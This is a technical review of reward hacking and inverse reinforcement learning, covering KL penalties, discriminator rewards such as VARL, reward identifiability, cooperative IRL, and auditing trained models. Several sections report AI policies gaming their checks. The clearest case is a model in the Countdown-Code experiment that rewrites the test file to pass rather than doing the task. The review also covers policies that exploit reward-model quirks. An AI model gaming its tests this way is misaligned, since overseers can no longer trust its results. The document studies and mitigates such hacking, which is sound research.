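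The usual defence against reward hacking is the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, it had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies exploited a language-model judge to a similar extent at every penalty weight from 0 to 0.1. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that this happens because the penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

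Another defence is to retrain the reward model on the policy's new outputs. *CoRe* (2026) does this for a video generator, after finding that a fixed reward kept rising while image quality declined. If human raters provide the training data, each round of retraining requires new comparisons. A discriminator can be retrained without new labels, because its training data are the same demonstrations and the policy's new outputs.

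### What changes when the discriminator keeps learning

Suppose a trick appears in 1% of demonstrations and the policy starts using it half the time. The best discriminator then scores an output containing the trick at 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02. The reward for the trick falls as the policy uses it more often.

This protection is incomplete. The discriminator may reward surface features. It may also stop detecting tricks it used to catch, as RARO's critic does without its store of earlier answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other can converge on a shared exploit.

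A discriminator can also penalise a policy for being better than the expert. Suppose the expert is right 80% of the time and the policy 95%. A discriminator that can recognise right answers would score them at 0.80/(0.80 + 0.95) ≈ 0.46 and wrong answers at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05) = 0.80. Training on that score alone would push the policy back towards the expert's error rate.

One way round this is to leave the goal to another reward and use the discriminator only to limit how the policy pursues it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study rewards that track the true objective under a base policy's ordinary behaviour but fail under optimisation. In their traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable stand-in for short commutes until the policy learns to block the motorway on-ramps, which lets the traffic already on the motorway flow freely. They prove that

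true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

where r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, each gain is in standard deviations, and χ² is the divergence between the occupancy measures of the new policy and the base policy. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of 0.5 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy could be worse than the base.

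Laidlaw and colleagues estimate this occupancy divergence with a GAIL-style discriminator and subtract it from the reward. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the base policy scored −72.6 thousand and unrestricted optimisation scored −599 thousand. The ordinary KL penalty on actions gave −73.4 thousand, no better than the base policy, while the occupancy penalty gave −47.6 thousand. For a chatbot that gives a single response, penalising occupancies is the same as penalising actions, so this advantage disappears. They expect it to return for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

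*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that staying close to a base policy helps only if that policy is reasonably good. Even then, a suitable penalty may not exist. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for an occupancy penalty that would rank a genuinely better policy above both the safe starting policy and a hacking one. On two of the four gridworlds tested, no weight on the KL version of the penalty achieved this in any of ten runs.

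### Multiplying a check by a discriminator

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, pull the policy towards demonstrations instead of a base policy. Their method, *Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (VARL), gives a response y the reward

R(y) = pass(y) × D(φ(y)),

where pass(y) is 1 if the response passes an automatic check and 0 otherwise. D is the discriminator's probability that the response is a demonstration, and φ selects the features the discriminator may use. GRPO trains the policy on this reward, while the discriminator learns to tell demonstrations from those of the policy's responses that pass the check.

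Multiplying the check's result by D instead of adding them matters most when a policy can cheat the check. Suppose a hack always passes but has a D of 0.02, while an honest attempt passes 20% of the time and has a D of 0.5. Adding the two terms gives the hack an average reward of 1.02 and the honest attempt 0.7. Multiplying them gives the hack 0.02 and the honest attempt 0.1 on average, so the honest attempt earns more. Damani and colleagues found that the choice made little difference when models fixed bugs, but on a task with a flawed check, the product discouraged hacking that the sum allowed.

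They also argue that the product puts correctness first, because a failed answer earns no reward however human it looks. That is true of any single answer but not of a whole policy. A policy that passes 90% of the time with an average D of 0.2 earns 0.18, while one that passes half the time with an average D of 0.5 earns 0.25. VARL can therefore favor a policy that gives fewer correct answers but stays closer to the demonstrations.

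The product also explains why the reward uses D itself. Log D is never above zero, so a passing answer would earn less than a failing one. AIRL's log-odds have the same problem whenever an answer looks more like the policy's work than the demonstrator's. GAIL's original reward, −log(1 − D), is positive but has no upper limit. It is 0.69 at D = 0.5 and 6.9 at D = 0.999, so a few answers that fool the discriminator could dominate an update. D stays between 0 and 1. With the best possible discriminator, its average over the policy's passing answers is

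½ − ¼ Σ (ρ − π)² / (ρ + π),

where ρ and π are the probabilities of each set of features among the demonstrations and the passing answers. The sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, another f-divergence, and is zero only when the two match.

The feature map φ helps keep the discriminator from relying on surface cues. For code, it removes the model's reasoning, which the demonstrations lack. For stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite writes a short description of the plot, style and tone, and the discriminator receives that instead of the story. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator the full stories, it relied heavily on length. The length of the policy's stories then swung up and down during training, and the policy won fewer comparisons. Choosing a feature map also means choosing what to imitate, because the policy gets no reward for matching anything the description omits.

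### Bug fixes, stories and a flawed test

The first experiment used 22,000 faulty Python programs, each with a human correction, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. VARL raised the share of programs fixed from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as the human ones. The model trained with RLVR reached similar accuracy but tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. A programmer reviewing the change would usually prefer the small edit.

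The second experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,000 prompts and stories from Reddit. No program can check a story, so a response passed if Gemini preferred it to the human one. On the test prompts, VARL raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by GPT-5.5. RLVR won slightly more often, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone and 30% were overwritten, compared with about 10% and almost none of the human stories. VARL's mix of stories was much closer to the human mix.

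The third experiment tested hacking directly, using a version of Countdown-Code in which the model returns both its solution and the file that tests it. The prompt asks for an unchanged test file, but training runs whatever test the model returns, so a model can pass by rewriting the test. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with RLVR after SFT, it soon stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test instead. VARL raised accuracy on the original test from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training on that test, and only about 1% of the model's answers were hacks. Hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, as one would expect if the discriminator had learned to recognise edited tests once they became common.

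Models trained using RLVR with a KL penalty towards the SFT model still hacked the reward more than 96% of the time at every penalty weight tested, up to 0.01. Damani and colleagues point out that a hacked answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one, so the penalty is small even though the behaviour is completely different. A stronger penalty might have reduced hacking, with some loss of accuracy.

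However, an edited test file is an unusually visible hack. A developer could prevent it by comparing the returned file with the original, or by ignoring the returned file. The experiment shows that a discriminator can find such a hack without anyone naming it in advance, but it is much weaker evidence about hacks that resemble legitimate solutions, such as a program that handles only the tested cases.

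Training on the discriminator's score alone kept edits small and hacking rare, but it did not meaningfully improve accuracy on bug fixing or Countdown-Code, and it raised the story win rate only marginally. Edit size is visible in every demonstration, but judging whether a program works requires understanding it. Bou and colleagues did train a model to give correct answers on another version of Countdown-Code using only a judge, but their judge had the puzzle's rules and they trained for thousands of steps, compared with about 120 in VARL's experiment.

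### Playing along with a musician

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, tested a similar idea on a model that plays chords to a live melody without knowing which notes come next. Their main reward measures how well the chords fit the melody. A policy can exploit it by repeating a few safe chords, which one musician in their study called "a little boring". They therefore added GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), where the discriminator D takes only the chords as input, and also penalized breaking simple rules.

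The table shows results on held-out melodies. Harmony is the fraction of the time the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity estimates the number of distinct patterns.

| Training | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
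| Chords in the dataset | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without reducing harmony, and the gain in diversity was consistent across three training runs. Twelve experienced musicians also rated the new system above an earlier one for speed of adaptation and their sense of control. That comparison is weaker evidence for the discriminator's effect, because the earlier system also used less training data and no entropy bonus. The musicians did not try the version that differed only in lacking the discriminator.

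Two further tests show the method's limits. Doubling the discriminator's weight, to push the policy harder towards realism, lowered harmony to 0.456 and slightly reduced diversity. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule penalties, the policy went back to hacking and produced sequences that were not valid chords. The discriminator should have recognised these easily, since the dataset contains none, but its reward did not prevent them. Restoring a single penalty for invalid output fixed most of the problem.

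### "Don't do anything I wouldn't do"

A discriminator can hold a policy near human behaviour, but the standard method is a KL penalty towards a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail even when the people are entirely trustworthy.

Their argument starts from the fact that imitation training minimises the forward divergence, KL(people ‖ model), which doesn't require the model to rule out what people never do. If the model gives a bad behaviour a probability of 1 in 22,000, a policy that always behaves that way has a KL divergence of only log 22,000 ≈ 10 from the model, even though its divergence from people could be infinite.

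A careful imitator will often leave such openings. In an unfamiliar situation it has no evidence about what people would do, so it spreads its probability over many possibilities, including simple ones. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computable pattern and favours those with short programs. One pattern is "imitate people until some new event happens, then maximise the reward". If the second part takes 20 extra bits to describe, the imitator gives this pattern at least about 2⁻²⁰ of the weight of plain imitation. A policy that switches to it then adds only about 14 nats of KL divergence in total, however long it acts afterwards. More training data makes new events harder to describe, which increases this divergence, but extremely slowly.

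An experiment tested whether real models leave such openings by having a policy based on the language model Mixtral play a teacher in a conversation. The policy was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, which the original Mixtral wrote. Its total KL divergence from Mixtral over 256 tokens was limited to either 10 or 20. The policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used much of the permitted divergence, but after them the original Mixtral also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching to that of the policy with the limit of 20 in 89% of comparisons.

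The experiment supports the claim that a policy can diverge sharply once to switch to a simple behaviour, then continue it with little further divergence. It therefore makes sense to track the total divergence as well as the average per token, since 0.02 per token adds up to 20 over 1,000 tokens. But the experiment does not test whether the highest-reward behaviours are generally simple. Silence earned a high reward here only because of how the sentiment model scored an empty reply. The theorem also concerns an imitator that nobody can build, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

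A discriminator that keeps learning avoids part of this problem. It trains by comparing the policy's own silences with real conversations, so it does not depend on the imitator's estimate of how often people fall silent. VARL also multiplies the reward by D, so an answer with a D close to zero loses nearly all its reward, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a KL penalty. But in a situation that no demonstration covers, the discriminator has no human behaviour to compare against and must also extrapolate.

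Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. If the set contains the true demonstrator, requiring a system to stay close to this imitator is at least as strict as requiring it to stay close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator efficiently, so there are no experiments.

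In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that such a plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another replied that normal behaviour may extend to new situations about as well as past rewards do. The first answered that rewards extend further, because a person can recognise a cured disease or a won chess game without being able to judge every step towards it. The objection also applies to VARL, where a correct solution can pass the check but earns little if no demonstrator would use its method, because its D is low. Cohen and colleagues accept a similar limitation, since they aim to avoid catastrophe and do not promise the best possible performance.

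Another reader suggested checking that behaviour looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary. A teacher's repeated silence may incur little penalty at each token but would look strange in a summary. VARL's story discriminator already works at the level of a summary, and it kept stories closer to the human mix than a token-level KL penalty did.

### When the demonstrations contain shortcuts

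An imitation reward discourages a shortcut only if demonstrators use it less often than the policy does. The Countdown-Code demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and about 10% of them were hacks. VARL still ended with a hacking rate of about 1%, lower than its theory predicts.

Suppose hacks always pass and honest attempts pass 60% of the time. If 10% of the policy's passing answers are hacks, as in the demonstrations, the best discriminator gives both kinds a D of 0.5. A hack then earns 0.5 and an honest attempt averages 0.3, so training should push the policy to hack more. Hacks and honest attempts become equally rewarding when about 21% of passing answers are hacks. On harder problems, where honest attempts pass, say, only 20% of the time, that share rises to about 61%.

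The better result in practice may come from the store of old answers that VARL uses to train its discriminator. After the burst of hacking around step 30, the store contained many hacks labelled as the policy's work, which would have kept the score for hacks low even after the policy stopped producing them. The run was also short, and hacking could return to the demonstrators' rate or exceed it with longer training or a less obvious shortcut.

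A KL penalty towards a model trained on flawed examples has a similar weakness. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) finds that the penalty pulls the policy back towards the base model's mix of correct and incorrect answers among those the checker accepts. This helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. In one experiment, ordinary training was already reducing the share of hacks, but a strong penalty cancelled the improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Removing shortcuts from the demonstrations before training avoids the problem under either method, but someone has to recognise them first.

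## Can behaviour determine what people want?

To remove shortcuts from a dataset, someone has to decide which of the demonstrators' habits are mistakes and which reflect what they want. If IRL could recover people's goals from their behaviour, this decision could be automated. The main theoretical objection is that behaviour alone does not determine those goals. Many rewards fit a perfect expert's behaviour, though the differences between them are mostly harmless while the environment stays the same. An imperfect expert's behaviour fits even opposite rewards, and choosing between them requires an assumption about how people go wrong.

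### A perfect expert

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step also leaves it unchanged, as long as the policy, unlike a language model, cannot change the number of steps.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, the kind of shaping AIRL tries to separate out, never changes the best policy. They also proved that any other change, apart from scaling, can alter the best policy in some environment. The two routes to the office, without discounting, give a small example. Let Φ be 20 at the midpoint of the bypass and zero everywhere else.

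| Stretch | Reward: minus the minutes | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass, first | −6 | +14 |
| Bypass, second | −10 | −30 |
| Town road, first | −4 | −4 |
| Town road, second | −20 | −20 |

A driver with the first reward dislikes spending time on the road, while a driver with the second enjoys joining the bypass and hates the rest of it. Under either reward, the bypass totals −16 and the town road −24, so both drivers take the bypass, and no record of their trips can show which driver has which reward.

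In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what unlimited data would reveal if the learner's model of the expert were right. An expert who always takes the best action shows which action is best in each state, but not by how much. An expert whose choices are noisy in a known way, as in maximum-entropy IRL, also reveals the size of the differences. That determines the reward up to shaping and one further change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average the same. Suppose the second stretch of bypass takes 5 minutes when clear and 15 when jammed, and each happens half the time. Rewards of −5 for a clear road and −15 for a jam average −10, and so do rewards of −20 and 0.

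This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the best policy for the same roads, but it matters a great deal when the roads change. If road widening ended the jams, the bypass would take 11 minutes, but a system with the second pair of rewards would score it at −26 and switch to the town road. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action's outcomes have changed, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can give the action any value in the new one. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome. Restricting the reward, as AIRL does, can avoid the problem if the true reward obeys the restriction. Demonstrations from several environments also narrow the range of possible rewards.

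### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues show that if raters compared every possible fragment of behaviour, with the noise of the Bradley–Terry model, their choices would determine the reward of every possible step. Comparisons of complete episodes leave some reward shaping undetermined. Raters who never make a mistake reveal less than raters who sometimes do, because the rate of mistakes shows how far apart two options are in reward.

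The order in which raters rank answers doesn't alone determine how cautious a model should be. Suppose raters always prefer a right answer to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to a wrong answer. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 fit that order, and so do 3, 2 and 0. If a model has a 50% chance of guessing right, a guess earns 1.5 on average, so the model should guess under the first set of rewards and say "I don't know" under the second.

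In RLHF, raters compare two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt would fit their choices equally well. The constant doesn't affect how those responses rank against each other, but it makes scores for different prompts incomparable. A company that sent its 100 lowest-scoring conversations to human reviewers might be selecting certain kinds of prompt rather than the worst responses.

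Zeng and colleagues note that the reward becomes unique if the reward of one reference response is known. For instance, a developer could set the reward of a refusal to zero for every prompt. But refusing to help with a poisoning is good and refusing to help with a recipe is bad, so the rewards would be unique without being comparable across prompts.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that give each response both an average reward and a spread, which represents disagreement or uncertainty. Comparisons alone cannot determine either one, because doubling every average and spread would leave the predicted choices unchanged. Adding absolute judgements, in the form of the probability that each response exceeds two fixed thresholds, determines both. If a response exceeds 0 with a probability of 84% and 1 with a probability of 50%, its average must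 be 1 and its standard deviation about 1. The thresholds also fix the constant that comparisons leave unknown for each prompt, provided that raters apply the same standard to every prompt.

Other data can therefore resolve much of the ambiguity that remains even when the expert is perfect. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that the same ambiguity affects attempts to infer a trained model's goals from its preferences.

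### An expert who makes mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair: a reward, and a *planner* that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts. For a commuter who always takes the faster bypass, all of these pairs fit:

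| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Short trips are good | Chooses the best route |
| Long trips are good | Chooses the worst route |
| Nothing matters | Takes the bypass whatever the reward |
| Each turn the commuter takes earns a point | Takes whatever earns most at once |

The second row reverses both the reward and the planner in the first. This never changes the behaviour, just as multiplying two numbers by −1 leaves their product unchanged. More generally, any reward fits any behaviour under some planner. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that without assumptions about the planner, an agent trying to help cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

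Watching a driver after the road widening could reveal how the driver's reward is divided between clear and jammed roads. More observation would not help with the commuter who wants long trips and always fails to get them, because that commuter would behave like an ordinary driver on any map.

Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when there are too many, cannot separate a person's reward from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and negating both parts adds only a few instructions. The last two rows of the table may even be simpler than the truth, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account has to add, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for wine, and why its effect differs for chocolate. The claim that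 realistic accounts are more complex is a conjecture supported by examples like this, but the result about negation does not depend on it.

Assuming that people get what they want more often than its opposite easily rules out the possibility that they want the reverse of what they pursue. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because no observation can establish them. Less extreme cases are harder to settle. For example, a commuter might take the slow town road because they like the shops or because they don't know about the bypass. A helpful system should mention the bypass only in the second case.

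People regularly make such judgements about each other and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions. Language models are trained on a vast number of these judgements and can reproduce many of them. That may make the assumptions much easier to supply, but a developer who relies on them still has to assume that they are right about what people want, and not just common in what people write.

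### The easy problem

In *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* (2015), Christiano imagines a researcher with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The researcher has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this simplified problem wide open.

The difficulty arises when a system is meant to do better than the person. If the aim is only to predict or copy behaviour, a more accurate model is always better. To improve on the behaviour, the system has to discard the mistakes and keep the rest, which requires an accurate model of the mistakes. Prediction accuracy cannot test that model, since a wrong division of behaviour into goals and mistakes may predict just as well as the right one. Christiano suspected that describing how people depart from rational pursuit of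 their goals would be no easier than describing all of human behaviour.

Inferring what people want from their behaviour is easier in narrow tasks. A driver going from one place to another has a fairly obvious goal, and a simple model of the driver's errors is accurate enough. Christiano doubted that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company, where many of the consequences are not covered by any simple description of the task.

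People may also have no single reward function to infer. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if some human values cannot be measured on a common scale, the "true utility function" does not exist. It also objects that IRL turns facts about what people do into instructions about what a machine should do, which overlaps with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The paper's first argument goes further than theirs, because even a perfect model of human error would not produce a single reward if people had none.

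### How a wrong model of the expert distorts the reward

In practice, researchers who use IRL assume that people act optimally or make random errors, and hope that this is close enough to the truth. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked how wrong the assumption can be before the inferred reward favours the wrong policy. If the method assumes a perfectly optimal expert, any departure from that assumption can lead to this error. A method that assumes Boltzmann noise, where better actions are exponentially more likely, avoids it as long as the expert's most frequent action in each state is the best one. This condition is broad, but a shared misconception can violate it. If most people give the same wrong answer to a question, the method infers that they want that answer.

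The discount rate is another weak point. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that an error in the assumed discount rate, however small, can lead to a reward that is far from correct. In 2022, they had presumed that a nearly correct rate would give a nearly correct reward. Suppose a driver discounts by 0.90 per step and the algorithm assumes 0.91. The algorithm can add 1,000 points for joining a road and subtract 1,099 for leaving it one step later, because the two cancel at 0.91. At the driver's real rate, they add up to 10.9 points, enough to outweigh a 10-minute delay.

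Small errors in the recorded behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. Under the noisy model, someone who picks A over B 50.25% of the time slightly prefers A, and someone who picks it 49.75% of the time slightly prefers B. The loss from confusing the two is small relative to the noise in the person's choices, but it could still matter, because those choices may be noisy because the decision is hard, not because it is unimportant.

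These are worst cases. An algorithm that penalises large rewards would be unlikely to choose +1,000 and −1,099, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the reward might avoid some of the results. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of people led to large errors in the reward, but better models reduced those errors. This is more encouraging than the theorems, which allow a tiny error to be as harmful as a large one.

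Two of these problems disappear for a single written response, because the environment is known exactly and developers usually don't discount future rewards. A third problem the review mentions, misjudging which options the person had, is more relevant to text. For example, a doctor who has never heard of a new drug won't mention it in any demonstration, and a method that assumes the doctor could have written any answer will count the omission as evidence against the drug.

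Researchers can also build a specific kind of error into the model. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues treat people as planners who plan a limited way ahead, act, and then plan again. Their system can infer a goal even from actions that fail to reach it. In settings where one kind of limitation explains most mistakes, this is the kind of model Christiano asked for.

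### Copying without inferring

Ho and Ermon's theorem lets anyone who only wants to imitate an expert avoid this problem. A policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure does as well as the expert under any reward, so the imitator need not know whether the commuter loves short trips or fails to get long ones. Skalse and Abate agree that an imitator does not need the true reward. Their results concern the use of IRL to find out what people want.

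Imitation limits performance. Christiano writes that a perfectly accurate model leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". A developer can raise the limit a little by making the model favour its most likely answers. Suppose 60% of experts give the right answer to a question and the rest split evenly among four wrong ones. An exact imitator is right 60% of the time, but a model that always gives the most common answer is always right. If 60% of the experts share a misconception, however, the same model is always wrong. Favouring common answers therefore already assumes a theory of human error, in which wrong answers vary more than right ones.

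In many language-model experiments, the expert, or teacher, is another model, such as GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1. The teacher's ability then limits the student's. This hardly matters for a much smaller student, but it matters more for a company training the strongest model available, which has no better teacher to copy. The student also copies the teacher's faults, including anything the teacher's developers got wrong about what people want. A reward inferred from the teacher's answers describes at best what the teacher's behaviour favours, and leaves open whether people want the same thing.

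Researchers can study a model's behaviour more thoroughly than a person's, because they can give it the same question a thousand times or put it in situations that no person would tolerate. They can come much closer to the complete knowledge of behaviour assumed in both Christiano's argument and Armstrong and Mindermann's, but both arguments still apply when that knowledge is complete.

### Letting the machine ask and the person teach

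In standard IRL, the machine observes an expert performing a task. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a game in which a human and a robot both act and both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. The robot doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own. For example, it learns to bring the human coffee without wanting coffee itself. Both players benefit when the robot understands the reward, so the human has an incentive to teach the robot, which in turn has an incentive to ask questions.

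Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that expert behaviour is not always the best way to teach a robot what a person wants. In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Working alone, the person should make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that sees this and assumes the person is acting as an expert will probably conclude that the person strongly prefers paperclips, and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that both are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

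Deliberate teaching can resolve ambiguity about a person's goal that remains when a robot only observes them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of these games in which standard inference cannot fully determine the goal, because several actions serve the task equally well. If the robot knows that the person is choosing among those actions to send a signal, it can identify the goal after a single step. They tested this on a simple block-building task.

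Larger games take a lot of computation to solve. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be rational. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies pairs who learn to cooperate over repeated rounds. Its algorithms eventually guarantee about 63% of the reward of the best joint strategy, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee more in every game if a standard assumption in complexity theory holds.

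Cooperation addresses ambiguity well, but irrationality only partly. The robot still needs a model of how the person's actions relate to the reward, and Malik and colleagues' version allows different models but doesn't specify which one is right. A person's answers to questions are also behaviour, so a sceptic could attribute them to a planner that always teaches the opposite of what the person wants. Assuming that people mostly try to teach what they want is reasonable, and much weaker than assuming that they act optimally. This assumption doesn't help when people are mistaken about what they want, though a robot that remains uncertain can still accept correction later.

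### Ranking the demonstrations

A person who plays a game badly may still know which attempts went better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) uses such rankings to outperform the best demonstration. Its method, T-REX, trains a network to give higher total reward to the better of two attempts, using the same loss as an RLHF reward model. Ordinary reinforcement learning then optimises that reward. Knowing that two attempts differ in quality rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, and trusting the ranking also rules out the negative of the true reward.

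Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on Atari games and on simulated robots that had to run forward as fast as possible. The robot demonstrations came from early stages of a policy's training, and for one robot the smallest set contained only the nine worst attempts. T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration and outperformed the leading imitation methods. It also worked with noisy rankings, and even when attempts were ranked only by the order in which a gradually improving learner had made them.

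In the robot experiments the rankings came from the true reward, so they were more reliable than human opinions would be. The tasks also suit extrapolation, because if running faster was better at every speed in the demonstrations, it is still better at twice that speed. Many qualities of a written answer don't extrapolate this way. Someone who ranks a 300-word explanation above a 200-word one might want no more than 400 words, but the ranking doesn't show that limit. A reward that keeps growing with length, the error Gao and colleagues described, fits the ranking just as well.

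## Can inverse reinforcement learning show what a trained model is optimising?

Unlike a person, a language model can have a known training reward, so an auditor can check the results of inverse reinforcement learning against it. In such tests, the method has recovered useful approximations of the training reward from models of up to 8 billion parameters. Auditors can learn much less this way about what a model would do in situations they did not sample, and a reward that fits a model's outputs need not correspond to a goal inside the model.

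### Comparing a model with its earlier self

The tests follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Train a base model with RLHF on a known reward, such as the score of a toxicity classifier.
2. Collect responses to the same prompts from the base model and the trained model.
3. Fit a reward that scores the trained model's responses above the base model's.
4. Compare this reward with the known one.
5. Train a fresh copy of the base model on the inferred reward, and check whether it ends up behaving like the trained model.

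In a real audit the true reward may be unavailable, which rules out step 4 but not step 5.

As in DPO, the method assumes that RLHF reached the best policy under its KL penalty. If so, the log of a response's probability after training divided by its probability before training equals its reward divided by β, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Suppose the base model answers politely 60% of the time and the trained model 90%. The log-ratio is 0.41 for a polite answer and −1.39 for a rude one, a gap of 1.8. With β = 0.5, the true rewards differ by 0.9. An auditor who doesn't know β can recover differences in reward only up to scale.

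The inferred reward omits habits that the two models share. If both flatter the user in 40% of their answers, it assigns no value to flattery, even though flattery is a large part of how the trained model behaves. The audit therefore explains only the changes RLHF made to what the model had already learned.

### A first attempt on small models

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) began with a toy task in which a 70-million-parameter Pythia model completed sentences with an adjective. RLHF reduced toxic adjectives from 151 in 500 completions to none. A reward fitted to outputs from before and after training separated toxic from non-toxic adjectives with 75% precision and 90% recall.

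The main experiment used Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The inferred reward was a single linear layer on top of the frozen base model. Maximum-margin training widened the gap between the rewards for non-toxic and toxic text, with a heavier penalty when the toxic text scored higher. But the examples appear to be human-written comments from Jigsaw, a dataset with toxicity labels, rather than the models' own outputs. If so, the experiment tests whether a language model's internal representations can distinguish toxic comments, not whether its behaviour reveals its reward.

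The main text gives accuracies of 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The detailed results on the 500 test comments imply about 75% and 85%, because the smaller model's reward caught only half of the toxic comments. The larger model's reward agreed with the actual training reward on just 72% of comments, less often than with the human labels. For an audit, it should agree more often with the training reward, because a faithful reconstruction should reproduce any mistakes in that reward.

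Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the inferred rewards. The table shows the probability of a toxic continuation on a set of risky prompts.

| Model | Before RLHF | Original reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The inferred reward matched the original in both cases, but this was easy for the larger model because the original reward had barely changed it. An auditor can infer little from training that barely changed the model. When the demonstrations came from an RLHF run that had hardly reduced toxicity, the reward inferred from the smaller model classified every comment as non-toxic, and the reward inferred from the larger model identified only 18% of the toxic ones.

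Even a single run left the reward ambiguous. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward after each of 60 passes through training and picked out eight versions that classified comments about equally well. Some gave large penalties to toxic text, and others gave large bonuses to non-toxic text. Part of this difference depends only on where zero is set, which comparisons cannot determine. The researchers regard the variety as a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. But an auditor needs to find the reward that shaped this particular model.

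### Giving hard examples more weight

The same group at Imperial College London published two follow-ups in October 2025. *Learning from Failures* introduces *failure-aware IRL*, which concentrates on pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. A second part of the reward model trains only on these failures and has to separate the two items in each pair by a wider margin. The extra weight on failures starts high and then decays, to avoid overfitting to noise. A separate schedule changes which pairs count as failures, so training starts with clear errors and moves on to subtler ones.

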